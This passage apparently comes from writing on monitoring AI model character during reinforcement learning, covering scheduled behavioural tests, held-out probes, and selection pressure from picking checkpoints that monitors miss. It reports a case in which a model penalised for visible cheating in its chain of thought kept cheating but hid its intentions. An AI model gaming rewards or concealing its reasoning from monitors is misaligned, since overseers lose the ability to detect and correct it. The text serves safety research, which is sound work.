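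Developers should run behavioural tests on a schedule as well as after alarms, because otherwise a model that evades the monitor will never be tested. For sycophancy, the tests should measure flattery and giving way on facts separately. They should preferably include some human ratings, since the automated judge may share the monitor's blind spots. A short reinforcement learning run with a reward known to be sound would show how far harmless training moves the monitor's readings. Error rates from supervised fine-tuning can't substitute for this run.

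Developers should keep at least one direction and one behavioural test out of every training decision. Restarting a run until a monitor flags nothing, or picking the checkpoint with the lowest reading, also selects for models whose unwanted traits the monitor misses. This selection pressure is much weaker than that from a reward applied at every step, but it adds up over many runs.

Developers already use related methods. Cundy and Gleave cite work in which OpenAI researchers penalised signs of cheating in a model's chain of thought, and the model kept cheating but learned to hide its intentions. Wong and colleagues based their activation probes on a design that Google DeepMind researchers developed for use with Gemini in production. Both methods detect particular kinds of misbehaviour, but neither tracks sycophancy, hallucination and malice across checkpoints, which a developer would need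 to do to follow a model's character through reinforcement learning.
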